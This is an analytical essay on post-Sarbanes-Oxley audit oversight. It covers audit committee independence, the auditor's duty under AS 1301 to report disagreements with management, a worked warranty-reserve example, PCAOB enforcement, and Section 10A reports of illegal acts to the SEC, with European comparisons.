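In a 2000 article, Carcello and Neal studied companies that were in financial distress in 1994. They found that auditors were less likely to issue a going-concern warning when more of the audit committee's members had ties to the company or its management. This warning is a statement in the audit report that there is substantial doubt whether the company can survive the next year. It may alarm lenders and suppliers, so management has reason to resent it.

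A 2003 article studied companies that had received a new going-concern warning between the late 1980s and the end of the 1990s. These companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards if their audit committee members were more independent, had more governance expertise and owned less of the company's stock. The effect of independence grew stronger over the period.

This is probably the best statistical support for the idea behind Section 301, and it predates the Act. In the 1990s some listed companies had fully independent committees and others did not, so Carcello and Neal could compare them. The Act removed most of that variation. But the companies they studied had chosen their own directors. Executives willing to accept independent directors may also be less inclined to punish an auditor, in which case forcing independent directors on more vindictive executives would achieve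 less than the comparison implies.

### Other changes in the same years

The improvements that auditors and directors describe may have little to do with the new reporting line, because the Act changed several other things at once. The PCAOB began inspecting accounting firms in 2003. Its inspectors select audits and read the auditor's working papers, so a partner under pressure from a finance chief can now point out that inspectors may ask why the firm gave in. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reviews the research and concludes that most of it finds that inspections improve audit quality, although the inspection model has strong critics. Any rise in audit quality after 2002 could therefore be due entirely to inspections rather than to audit committees.

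Internal-control audits began within weeks of the committee rule's final deadline for most American companies. For fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004, the auditors of larger companies also had to give an opinion on the company's internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud in its records. This work was expensive, so higher audit fees after 2004 don't show that committees were paying for better audits. It also gave auditors another finding to publish, and so another way to put pressure on management. The directors in the 2013 interviews named the internal-control requirements as one of the two reasons their committees had improved.

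Chief executives and chief financial officers also had to certify their companies' reports personally, and the auditors interviewed in 2006 thought this had made financial reporting more honest. After Andersen collapsed, its clients needed new auditors and the remaining firms had more work, so losing any one client must have been easier to bear for a while.

The risk of paying settlements themselves might well have led directors to prepare harder for meetings, whatever the SEC's rule required. According to McGrane, former Enron directors paid about $13 million of their own money to help settle an investor class action, and former WorldCom directors paid nearly $18 million. Company insurance and indemnities had almost always covered such costs before. McGrane argues that the Act exposed audit committee members to more liability but did not significantly raise the legal standard for judging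 their conduct.

British evidence also points to the importance of enforcement. *Auditor–Client Interactions in the Changed UK Regulatory Environment* examined 45 discussions and negotiations between auditors and management at nine companies and compared the results with a model built from British cases in 1997. The main participants in the older model were the finance chief and the audit partner. Interviewees at all nine companies now also included the audit committee chair, but the national body that enforces the accounting rules had the strongest influence on the discussions. This suggests that the regulator did more than the committee chair to shape the outcomes, though nine British companies are a slender basis for conclusions about the United States.

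A cleaner test would compare similar companies with and without the new committee rule, but few companies are suitable. Rule 10A-3 covered nearly every listed company within about two years of its adoption. Companies whose shares trade only over the counter were exempt, though their auditors still face PCAOB inspections and their executives must still certify the accounts. But these companies are usually much smaller and financially weaker than listed ones, and many were too small to need the internal-control audit, so a difference between the two groups would be hard to attribute to the committee rule.

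### Why the reform may still have worked

A defender of the Act can accept most of these findings. Both auditors and directors report that committees became more active and more competent, and nobody in the interview studies seems to want the old arrangement back. In a Tokyo speech, *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Post-Enron Environment*, a PCAOB speaker said that in many ways the most concrete change since the Act was in the relationship between companies, their auditors and their audit committees. The PCAOB is not a neutral judge, since the Act created it, but the auditors agreed with it on this point.

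Management's view is useful to the committee because the finance staff work with the auditors daily and know whether the team understands the business, meets its deadlines and asks sensible questions. A committee that refused to hear that view would choose badly. The danger is limited to cases where management wants to replace a firm because the firm resisted it. The committee has the legal power to refuse in those cases, and a finance chief who expects a refusal may never make the request.

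If a committee has approved every recommendation management has made for ten years, it may be a rubber stamp, or management may have learned to recommend only what the committee would accept. Most of the research on hiring has trouble separating these explanations, since an auditor asked who "drives" the decision would say management in both cases. Carcello and Neal's work on dismissals has less of this problem than the interviews do, because it begins with an event that gives management a motive to retaliate against the auditor.

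The same reasoning applies to disputes that the auditor and management settle early. If the chief financial officer concedes because the committee would have sided with the auditor, the committee has influenced the result without discussing it. Committees are often absent from discussions of reporting issues, at least in Britain. *Boundary Spanning and Gatekeeping Roles of UK Audit Committees*, a large survey covering 32 financial reporting issues, collected 5,445 reports of discussions, of which 37 percent involved the finance chief, the audit partner and the committee or its chair together. The survey cannot show how many of the other discussions went differently because somebody could have called in the committee.

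It is also unclear whether management's control over hiring auditors changes how they behave once hired. *Auditor Hiring Control*, a working paper posted in January 2023, reports that management remains involved in hiring but treats the effect on financial reporting as an open question. It describes separate experiments with highly experienced auditors and with people who prepare companies' accounts, which varied who controlled the auditor's appointment. They tested whether this affected how much auditors restrained earnings management (adjusting the accounts to reach a desired profit) and how aggressively preparers reported. Such experiments can isolate the effect of hiring control, which interviews and company records cannot, but the participants do not stand to lose a real client.

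The defence that rests on early settlements holds only if the committee is likely to hear about a disagreement, because otherwise the chief financial officer will not concede for fear of the committee. Section 301 makes the committee responsible for resolving disagreements but does not require management to report them. The people most likely to know about a disagreement are the auditor and the executives, and the executives may prefer to keep quiet.

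## What auditors must tell the audit committee, including disagreements with management

The PCAOB requires auditors to report disputes with management to the audit committee because executives may keep them to themselves. AS 1301, the PCAOB standard on communications with audit committees, lists what the auditor must tell the committee in every audit of a public company. Much of the list is routine, such as the timetable and the names of other accounting firms that will do part of the work. The more important items are facts that management might not volunteer, for example that the company's estimates all lean towards higher profit, that the finance staff held back documents, or that the auditor and the chief financial officer argued for two weeks about a reserve.

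The duty to report disagreements is older than the PCAOB and was part of Statement on Auditing Standards No. 61, which the accounting profession wrote for itself and applied from 1989. The PCAOB replaced and expanded that statement in August 2012, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB focuses on audit committee interactions with auditors*. The new standard, first issued as *Auditing Standard No. 16*, applied to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2012.

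Andersen already had a duty to report disagreements with Enron's management, but the duty achieved little. The sharpest arguments took place inside the firm, between Carl Bass's group and an audit team that had accepted Enron's practices. An auditor that gives way early may have no disagreement to report. Boards elsewhere have also been surprised. In *PCAOB Adopts Auditing Standard No. 16, Communications with Audit Committees* (2012), James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman and formerly an adviser to boards, said that many had asked with regret, "why didn't the auditors tell us about this?"

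### What management might not volunteer

A company can make its results look better without recording any wrong figure. Suppose it makes five large estimates, each within the range the auditor considers reasonable, but all at the end that raises profit. The auditor has no error to correct and will give a clean opinion. AS 1301 still requires it to tell the audit committee that the estimates, taken together, suggest bias. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results, gives other signs of bias. Management may correct the errors that lowered profit and leave the ones that raised it, or its estimates may be at the cautious end of the range one year and the optimistic end the next. The committee is the auditor's main recourse for this kind of problem, because the auditor can't effectively threaten an adverse opinion when every number is defensible.

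The auditor must also tell the committee about misstatements, which are differences between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. The auditor lists those it finds, apart from clearly trivial ones, and asks management about them. It must give the committee the same schedule of uncorrected misstatements that it gave management. Several commenters thought a summary would be enough, but the PCAOB kept the item-by-item schedule because a summary might not be informative. The auditor must also warn the committee that an error too small to matter this year could make later accounts materially wrong.

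A corrected misstatement does not appear in the published accounts, but it may be a sign that the company's own checks are weak. AS 1301 therefore requires the auditor to report corrections of errors that the company might not have found without the audit, and to discuss what they imply about its financial reporting. The requirement does not cover errors that management found itself, since the auditor may not know of them all.

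The auditor must tell the committee about difficult or contentious matters on which it consulted outside the audit team, if it reasonably judges them relevant to the committee's oversight. Statement No. 61 had no such requirement. Andersen's Professional Standards Group was outside the audit team, so under the present rule Enron's directors should have heard that the accounting for the Raptors was contentious. They might still not have heard that Bass opposed it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standard No. 16* (2012), which sets out the PCAOB's reasoning, explains that the requirement concerns the matters on which the auditor consulted, not the parties to the consultation.

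A finance chief who dislikes the auditor's answer may put the same question to another accounting firm. This may be an honest request for a second view or the start of opinion shopping, the search for an auditor who will accept a treatment that the present one resists. If the auditor knows about the consultation and has a concern about the matter, it must give the committee its own views. But AS 1301 does not require management to reveal the consultation. The PCAOB also considered covering management's consultations with law firms and consultants, but left them out after many commenters objected that auditors could not know about all of them.

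The auditor should also discuss with the committee any significant issues it discussed with management in connection with being hired or retained, including how the accounting rules would apply. If a firm bidding for the audit told the finance chief that it could accept an accounting treatment the current auditor resists, it would have to tell the committee too. The requirement probably does not cover the subtler efforts to win over executives that Fiolleau and colleagues observed.

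The auditor must also report significant difficulties during the audit. These include long delays by management, unavailable staff, refusal to provide information, unreasonable restrictions on the auditor's work and too little time to finish the audit. A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If key documents arrive two days before the annual report is due, the auditor must either delay the report or accept weaker evidence. In a serious case, the auditor may qualify its opinion, give no opinion or resign because of the missing evidence.

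AS 1301 also requires the auditor to tell the audit committee about any complaints it learns of concerning the company's accounting. Illegal acts have a separate procedure, which can end with a report to the SEC.

### Disagreements that the two sides have settled

Paragraph .22 of AS 1301 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee about disagreements with management, "whether or not satisfactorily resolved", that could be significant to the financial statements or the audit report. This includes small disagreements that could be significant together.

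The PCAOB's examples include disagreements about how an accounting rule applies to a particular transaction, the basis for an estimate, the scope of the audit, and the wording of the company's disclosures or the audit report. AS 1301 has no numerical threshold for significance, so the auditor has to judge whether a disagreement is significant.

One commenter argued that the auditor should report a resolved disagreement only if the auditor thought it deserved the committee's attention. The PCAOB replied that the committee might need to know about areas of tension between the auditor and management. It also noted that a company that changes its auditor may have to disclose some disagreements publicly, although Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which governs that disclosure, defines disagreements more narrowly.

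Paragraph .22 requires auditors to report disagreements even after they are resolved. Otherwise, a chief financial officer could argue with the auditor for weeks, concede part of the point at the last moment, and keep the whole dispute from the directors. The requirement gives executives some reason not to start a dispute over a weak position.

The one exception is that a difference of opinion does not count as a disagreement if it was based on incomplete facts or preliminary information and the auditor resolved it by obtaining additional relevant facts before issuing its report. This exception is sensible because auditors start with partial information and raise many questions that a further document answers, and a committee would soon stop reading if it received them all.

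But the exception applies only if the auditor gives way because of new facts, not because it tires of the argument or accepts a compromise to meet the filing deadline. Only the auditor knows why it changed its mind, and a partner who wants to spare the finance chief embarrassment can often point to some late piece of evidence. This seems the easiest way to get around the paragraph without openly breaking it.

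Under AS 1301, management may present some other items on the list, such as the company's main accounting policies, if the auditor confirms that the presentation was adequate. This exception does not cover disagreements, so the committee should hear about those from the auditor.

### Timing, form and the overlapping rules

The auditor must make all these communications in a timely manner and before it issues its report. Under the old standard they were "incidental to the audit" and could come after the report, when the committee could do little about a dispute. If a matter is urgent, the auditor may tell the committee's chair first, but it must still inform the committee before issuing the report.

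Some commenters wanted the PCAOB to set deadlines for particular matters, for example before the company announces its earnings. The PCAOB declined because the right timing varies with the circumstances. Many companies announce their annual results before they file the audited accounts, so an auditor can report a dispute after investors have seen the profit figure and still comply. Any correction would then be public and embarrassing, which gives both management and the committee a motive to decide that the error is immaterial.

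The auditor may speak or write to the committee, unless a rule requires writing. Some commenters wanted everything in writing. The PCAOB acknowledged that written information often makes complex matters easier to understand, but it preferred to leave room for conversation. Either way, the auditor must record the communication in its working papers in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand it. Such a record would have been useful after Enron, when directors and auditors remembered the same briefings differently.

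SEC Rule 2-07, whose text is in FindLaw's *Communication with audit committees*, overlaps with AS 1301. It carries out another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and requires the auditor to report three kinds of information before the company files the audit report:

- all critical accounting policies and practices
- alternative treatments, permitted by the accounting rules, that the auditor discussed with management for material items, with their consequences and the one the auditor prefers
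- other material written communications between the auditor and management, such as a schedule of errors that management has not corrected

Rule 2-07 does not mention disagreements. The audit committee can infer one if the auditor prefers a different treatment from the one in the accounts, but only where accounting rules permit both. If the auditor and management argue in meetings and by telephone about whether a treatment is permitted, Rule 2-07 may not require the auditor to report the argument. AS 1301 covers such disagreements.

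Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 260, which refers to "those charged with governance" because company boards take different forms. Like AS 1301, it covers significant difficulties and the quality of the company's accounting. It requires auditors to report significant matters they discussed with management, and its explanatory material gives disagreements as an example, with a similar exception for early differences. Unlike AS 1301, it also requires auditors to evaluate whether communication with the directors has worked in both directions. The PCAOB proposed the same duty but dropped it after commenters argued that an auditor's own evaluation would not show what the committee had understood.

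### A dispute about a warranty reserve

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances is about to report a pre-tax profit of $100 million, and its auditor treats a $5 million error as material. The accounts include a $38 million reserve for warranty repairs, management's estimate of what customers will claim on products already sold. The auditor studies the failure rates and concludes that the reserve should be at least $46 million. After weeks of argument, the auditor and management settle on $43 million.

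Under AS 2810, if the recorded figure is outside the range of reasonable estimates, the misstatement is the difference between that figure and the closest reasonable estimate. The reserve was therefore $8 million too low at first. That is material, so the auditor could not have given a clean opinion. Raising the reserve by $5 million cuts pre-tax profit to $95 million and leaves an error of $3 million, which is below the threshold.

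| Amount | Paragraph of AS 1301 | What the auditor must tell the committee |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million in dispute | .22 | The auditor and management disagreed about the reserve, even though they have since settled |
| $5 million corrected | .19 | The audit led to a correction that the company might not have made by itself, and what this implies for its financial reporting |
| $3 million remaining | .18 | The uncorrected error, why it is immaterial, and the risk that it makes later accounts materially wrong |

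A director could add the corrected $5 million to the remaining $3 million and work out that the reserve had been $8 million short, but without paragraph .22 might assume that management had made an honest mistake and mostly fixed it when the auditor pointed it out. The report of a disagreement shows that management defended the lower figure.

The reserve is probably also a critical accounting estimate, meaning a material one that depends on highly uncertain judgements. If so, the auditor must describe how management arrived at it, including the most subjective assumptions, and explain its own conclusion on whether the figure is reasonable. Here it would have to say that $43 million is still too low. An auditor can give a clean opinion on accounts containing a number it believes is wrong if the error is immaterial.

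Under Rule 2-07, the auditor would also have to give the committee its schedule showing the remaining $3 million. The rule would cover the original $8 million gap only if it appeared in a material written communication with management.

The $3 million shortfall could still matter. If the auditor has found another $2.5 million of overstated profit, the combined error is $5.5 million and management must correct some of it. Small errors can also be material because of their nature. AS 2810 gives the example of an intentional misstatement, and the auditor would have to consider carefully whether a $3 million shortfall was material if it let the company meet its profit target. The committee is well placed to ask why management does not just record the extra $3 million.

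Suppose that in the last week management produced new test results showing that a redesigned motor fails less often, and the auditor lowered its minimum to $43 million as a result. Their earlier difference would have rested on incomplete facts, so there would be no disagreement to report under paragraph .22. No misstatement would remain either. The auditor would still have to report the $5 million correction to the committee if the company might not have made it without the audit.

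In another variation, the auditor considers any figure from $46 million to $54 million reasonable and $50 million the best estimate. Management records $46 million from the start. The accounts then contain no misstatement, although profit is $4 million higher than it would be at the auditor's best estimate. The committee would hear about the $4 million only if the auditor saw it, perhaps along with other estimates, as a sign of management bias.

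### When committee members back the auditor

Telling the committee about a dispute helps the auditor only if the directors are willing to take the auditor's side. In a 2001 experiment by DeZoort and Salterio, 68 audit committee members read a case in which the auditor wanted the accounts to follow the substance of a transaction instead of its legal form, and were asked whom they would support. Members with more experience as independent directors gave the auditor more support, as did those who knew more about auditing. Members who were both directors and senior managers were more inclined to support management.

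Those results fit the case for independent committees, but the researchers could not assign careers at random, and people who choose to become professional directors may differ in other ways from those who stay in management.

In a 2003 experiment on proposed corrections to the accounts, DeZoort, Hermanson and Houston reported more support for the auditor when the accounting question was precise than when it depended on judgement, and when the auditor explained why the error mattered as well as its size. The warranty dispute would therefore be hard to win, because it is about an estimate. The auditor would do better to tell the committee that the $8 million decides whether the company meets its target than to give only the percentage of profit.

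In a 2008 article, the same three researchers compared committee members' responses from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found stronger support for auditors afterwards. The change could be due to committee members' new responsibilities, or to the publicity about Enron and WorldCom, which had shown directors what might happen to them.

In a 2003 experiment, Ng and Tan had auditors judge how a negotiation with a client would turn out. They varied whether the company had an effective audit committee and whether the accounting rules gave explicit guidance. The committee made more difference to the auditors' expectations when there was no explicit guidance. An auditor who can't point to a clear rule has to argue from judgement, and so has more need of directors who will listen.

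These experiments have the same weakness as those on hiring control. The participants had nothing real at stake, because a committee member filling in a questionnaire does not have to face the chief executive at the next board meeting.

### Whether auditors comply

PCAOB inspectors check the auditor's communications with the committee when they review an audit. *Audit Focus* (2024), a PCAOB staff bulletin mainly for firms that audit smaller companies, reported that staff were still finding "a large number of deficiencies". Auditors commonly failed to tell committees about all the serious weaknesses they had found in internal controls, or about the errors management had corrected. Others did not pass on the letter in which management vouches for the information it gave the auditor. Some did not name the other firms that worked on the audit.

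Some of these omissions seem clerical, but failing to report corrected errors is more serious. In the warranty example, the committee would see the remaining $3 million error but never learn that the audit had already led to a $5 million correction.

The staff recommended mandatory templates for each stage of the audit, with a review by the partner in charge. Templates should help auditors who forget to report something. They are less likely to help when an auditor would rather not mention a disagreement with management, because the partner decides whether to enter "none" on the line for disagreements.

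In July 2023 the PCAOB fined five firms a total of $195,000 after collecting information from a number of firms at once. Three had provided services without the audit committee's advance approval, and two had failed to make or document required communications, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Five Firms for Violations Concerning Audit Committee Communications* (2023). In a later round the PCAOB fined six firms a total of $255,000. All six had failed to tell audit committees about other firms or people who would take part in the audit, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases flood of fines and sanctions*. Four more firms paid a total of $240,000 in the February 2024 round. The average fine per firm in these rounds ranged from $39,000 to $60,000.

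The PCAOB penalised another four firms in September 2024, one of which had not told a client's audit committee in writing about all the material weaknesses in the client's controls, according to The Trusted Professional. Compliance Week put the total at 17 firms since July 2023. The early settlements involved no Big Four firm, according to Mayer Brown's *Recent PCAOB sweeps pressure audit committees*, but Ernst & Young's Swiss firm was among those penalised in September 2024.

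None of the failings that these accounts describe in detail is an unreported disagreement. This could mean that auditors generally obey paragraph .22, or equally that breaches are hard to detect. An inspector can easily see that a list of participating firms is missing from the committee papers. But if the auditor gave way to management and its working papers record only the final figure, the inspector has no sign of the disagreement.

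The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts what the PCAOB may disclose about its inspections, even to the audit committee of a company whose audit it has inspected. When commenters on the 2012 standard asked the PCAOB to require auditors to share inspection findings with the committee, it replied that it could not compel firms to reveal nonpublic findings. The committee may still ask its auditor about them, and the Act does not prohibit the auditor from answering.

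The PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all of its pending rule-writing projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less effort on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This approach is based on QC 1000, a standard that requires firms to design such systems and report on them every year. The amended version, which the SEC approved on 2 November, takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

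A firm-wide approach suits omissions caused by missing templates and poor training. It suits paragraph .22 less well, because any evidence of a suppressed disagreement would be in the file of a single audit.

The PCAOB is still pursuing enforcement. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the board has created five specialist units in its enforcement division. According to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026), a federal court in Washington ruled in the board's favour on 30 September 2026 in a case that arose from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors.

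### Critical audit matters

Investors see almost nothing of what the auditor tells the committee, except for critical audit matters. Auditors of large companies have had to describe these in their public reports since 2019, and auditors of most other public companies since 2020. PCAOB standard AS 3101 defines a critical audit matter as one that the auditor communicated, or had to communicate, to the audit committee, that relates to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex auditor judgement. The auditor must explain why the matter was critical and how the audit dealt with it.

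AS 1301 helps determine what the public can learn from the audit report. An auditor that wrongly fails to tell the committee about a matter cannot omit it from the report for that reason, because the definition of a critical audit matter includes matters the auditor should have communicated.

In the warranty example, the reserve would be a strong candidate for a critical audit matter because it is large compared with the $5 million threshold and depends on a forecast of repairs that customers have not yet requested. In the report, the auditors might say that the estimate required difficult judgement about failure rates, and that they tested the company's repair data and consulted an engineer. They would not have to mention the original $38 million, their own minimum of $46 million, or the disagreement. AS 3101 requires auditors to describe the hard judgement, but they generally do not have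 to publish information about the company that the company has not disclosed.

AS 1301 requires the auditor to give the audit committee a draft of the audit report and discuss it with them, so the committee sees the wording before investors do. Directors can then correct mistakes, but they can also press the auditor to disclose less, as some partners complained in interviews. The same directors decide whether to reappoint the auditor.

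The average number of critical audit matters has been falling. When the PCAOB asked the public in June 2026 what it should work on, it proposed researching why, and whether the descriptions are useful, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time*. The decline may be innocent, if auditors at first reported too many matters out of caution or if some accounting questions have become easier with practice, but auditors may also have learned how little they can publish. The PCAOB also proposed studying a complaint that some areas in which auditors had significant difficulty do not meet the definition of a critical audit matter, even though investors might benefit from hearing about them. For instance, if a company delays or withholds information, the auditor must report the difficulty to the committee, but it may involve no complex judgement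 and so fall outside the definition.

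## How an auditor's warning reaches the SEC when the company does not act

Under AS 2405, the standard on clients' illegal acts that the PCAOB (2023) has proposed to replace, auditors are not ordinarily responsible for telling outsiders about a violation, with a few exceptions such as answering a subpoena. The most important exception is Section 10A(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in December 1995. It can require an auditor to report a client's illegal act to the SEC, but only after management and the board have had a chance to correct the problem.

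### From the audit team to the SEC

The procedure starts when the auditor learns that an illegal act may have occurred. The U.S. Code defines an illegal act as any act or omission that violates a law, or a rule with the force of law, so a bribe or an illegal discharge of waste counts as well as false accounting. The auditor must determine whether the act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. It must tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee is adequately informed. The act does not have to be material at this stage, and the auditor may leave out only acts that are clearly inconsequential.

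The next step has a much higher threshold. The auditor must report directly to the full board of directors if it concludes that:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements
- senior management has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made it do so
- this failure is reasonably expected to justify either a departure from the standard audit report or the auditor's resignation

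From then on the deadlines are short. Suppose a company has booked $30 million of sales that its customers can cancel under secret side letters. The audit committee knows, but the chief executive refuses to correct the accounts and the board does not overrule him. The auditor gives the board its report on a Monday. The company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has not received the copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it resigns.

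The auditor must act if it has no copy of the company's notice to the SEC after one business day, so it does not have to find out what the company told the SEC.

Under Rule 10A-1, which the SEC wrote to carry out these provisions and which FindLaw reproduces, the company sends its notice to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. The company must identify itself and its auditor, state when it received the auditor's report, and attach either the report or a summary. It may add its own views. The company accused of the act writes the summary, which must describe the act and its possible effect on the accounts. Section 10A does not expressly require the auditor to correct a summary it finds misleading, as long as it received its copy of the notice. The SEC's rule for securities brokers and dealers is stricter on this point. Their auditors must notify the SEC of certain violations and control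 weaknesses if the firm fails to do so or sends a notice the auditor disagrees with.

The SEC treats Section 10A notices as investigative records and does not publish them, so investors may keep buying the shares while SEC staff investigate. The company's other disclosure duties still apply, so it must report the auditor's resignation on Form 8-K if the auditor resigns.

### Protection from lawsuits and penalties for silence

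Section 10A(c) bars private lawsuits against an auditor over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report that the auditor sends to the SEC under these provisions, so a client accused of breaking the law cannot sue the auditor over the report. Rule 10A-1 extends this protection to an auditor's report that the company attaches to its notice.

The protection covers only what the auditor says in the report. Investors can still sue over a clean opinion the auditor gave the year before, and a report to the SEC may prompt them to. The audit committee can also replace the firm, which would then lose its fee. Because the report is confidential, the auditor gets no public credit for making it.

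If an auditor wilfully fails to send a required report, the SEC can bring a cease-and-desist proceeding and impose a civil penalty on the auditor and anyone else who caused the failure, such as an individual partner. It can also seek court injunctions or suspend accountants from practising before it.

These penalties apply at the last step. An auditor owes the SEC a report only if it concludes that an illegal act is material and unremedied. Section 10A was already in force when Andersen approved Enron's accounts, but for this reason it made no difference.

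### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

Few companies or auditors used the route in its early years. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted 29 filings with the SEC by 15 May 2003, although the requirement had applied to fiscal years beginning in 1996 or later. Only six had arrived by mid-December 1999. By comparison, the SEC received about 2,800 notices of auditor changes in the 2002 fiscal year alone, roughly half of them because Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

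The SEC received few reports, but its officials told GAO that they investigated every one. Of the 29 companies, 8 had faced SEC action and 10 were still under investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company was tiny or had gone out of business and others because it had fixed the problem after talking to SEC staff. The eight actions involved problems such as fraudulently valued assets, understated inventory and revenue that the company should not have recorded.

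These counts are more than twenty years old. They end before most companies had to comply with the new audit committee rule and before PCAOB inspections were well established, so the current rate could be quite different.

The SEC filed its first actions against auditors for breaching Section 10A's reporting requirements on 31 October 2000, and had filed seven by May 2003. Six had settled. In five of those, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practice before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid money penalties.

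More recent cases have mostly concerned failures earlier in the process, according to the PCAOB. In 2017 it settled with the accounting firm Seale and Beers, which had not included procedures to determine whether cash transactions in a corporate officer's personal bank account were a prohibited loan or another illegal act. In 2020 the SEC settled with Brian Dee Matlock, an accountant who had failed to determine whether suspicious circumstances at a client were evidence of illegal acts. The PCAOB's inspectors also found auditors who had not treated loans to executives as illegal, even though the company had disclosed the loans in its financial statements or accompanying documents. In these cases the auditors had the evidence but did not consider whether it showed a violation, so they never reached the steps that lead to a report to the SEC.

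### Why auditors rarely report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, told GAO that in most cases management or the board acts promptly once the auditor raises an illegal act, often with lawyers involved, so there is nothing to report. This is plausible, since a company can end the procedure at any time before the board receives the auditor's report by taking "timely and appropriate" remedial action. The prospect of the SEC finding out within days also gives the auditor a strong argument for action, and if the board gives way, there is no filing for GAO to count.

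But the institute represents auditors and had not studied the question. The seven actions against auditors are evidence that deterrence was only part of the explanation. By 2003 the SEC had received about four reports for each time it accused an auditor of failing to report, and those accusations cover only the failures it detected.

Many auditors probably find it easier to resign than to report a client to the SEC. An auditor that has already reported to the board cannot avoid the SEC by resigning, but one that resigns while still gathering facts may never reach the three conclusions that require a report. It must still tell the audit committee about the illegal acts it has detected, but it does not have to tell the SEC. In 2003, SEC staff were reading the letters that auditors sent when they stopped working for a client, along with companies' own notices, partly to look for reports that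 should have been filed.

The three conclusions are also hard for an accountant to reach with confidence. The auditor must judge whether somebody broke the law, usually while the company's lawyers are arguing that nobody did, and then decide whether the board's response is adequate. The Act does not define an adequate response. A board that has hired a law firm to investigate can say that it is acting, and the auditor may want to accept that.

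An auditor can report only what it finds. The PCAOB cites an estimate by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They use "fraud" loosely to include other misconduct, and they do not estimate how many of the undetected cases the auditor knew about. If auditors knew about few of them, requiring auditors to look harder for misconduct would achieve more than strengthening their duty to report it.

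### The European duty to report

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Article 12 of Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016, covers auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. They must promptly tell the company's supervisory authorities about information from the audit that may lead to a material breach of the laws governing its authorisation or activities, a material threat to or doubt about its continued functioning, or a refusal to give an audit opinion or an adverse or qualified one. A member state may direct these reports to the regulator of auditors instead. An auditor who reports in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal duty of confidentiality.

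A European auditor does not have to wait for the board to fail to act, and the company cannot prevent a report just by promising to deal with the problem. An auditor who doubts that a bank can survive must also tell the supervisor, even if nobody has broken a law. An American auditor with the same doubt would put it in the audit report and have nothing to send the SEC under Section 10A. Article 7 of the same regulation is closer to the American procedure, since an auditor who suspects fraud or another irregularity must ask the company to investigate, and must inform the authorities if the company does not.

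The American design gives executives more reason to be frank with the auditor, because they can fix a problem before a regulator hears of it. Its weakness is that the auditor, who would like to keep the client, judges the remedy. The European rule leaves less to the auditor's judgement, but a reluctant auditor can still decide that a breach is not "material".

### The PCAOB's attempt to widen the search

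AS 2405 dates from 1988 and divides illegal acts into two kinds. Some, such as tax violations, directly change the amounts in the accounts, and the auditor must plan its work to have reasonable assurance of catching the material ones. Others, such as breaches of environmental or workplace safety law, affect the accounts only indirectly, usually through a fine. For these, the auditor mainly asks management about violations, obtains a written statement from it and watches for signs of violations during other work. But indirect violations can be very expensive for investors. The PCAOB pointed to anti-money-laundering and environmental rules, and cited scandals including Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions.

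In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to drop the distinction. Auditors would have had to identify the laws whose violation could reasonably have a material effect on the financial statements, assess the risk of such violations, and look for information that one had occurred. They would have had to tell management and the audit committee about a possible violation, and later about the results of their evaluation. Section 10A would not have changed, so the conditions for a report to the SEC would have stayed the same, but auditors would have had more potential violations to evaluate.

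Both of the board's accountants voted against the proposal, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). One of them, PCAOB member Duane DesParte, supported removing the distinction between direct and indirect effects. He objected to the requirement to look for information indicating violations, which he read as covering any law, anywhere in the company, regardless of materiality. He argued that auditors would need lawyers from many specialties on most audits, at great cost. He also doubted that audit committees would benefit from hearing about possible violations before the auditor had evaluated them.

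DesParte's reading may be too broad. In its economic analysis, the PCAOB described the search as limited to laws whose violation could be material. But he was objecting to the wording of the rule, and an auditor facing an inspection would reasonably plan for the wider reading. His point about expertise is harder to answer, since just listing the laws that could seriously damage a multinational if broken takes a lot of legal work.

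Accounting firms opposed the proposal too. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2023), which represents them, argued that the proposal could give auditors responsibilities for legal violations that went well beyond management's own. Public companies, stock exchanges and the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, according to *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024). In support, the Consumer Federation of America argued that auditors often miss violations under the existing rules and that this harms investors.

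The PCAOB held a roundtable in March 2024 and reopened the comment period until 18 March, but its *Docket 051* (2023) lists no final rule. In November 2024, days after PCAOB staff had published a guide to auditors' existing duties, a spokesperson said the board would take no further action that year. A new administration was about to take office, and some observers already doubted the SEC would approve the standard. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the decision "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms".

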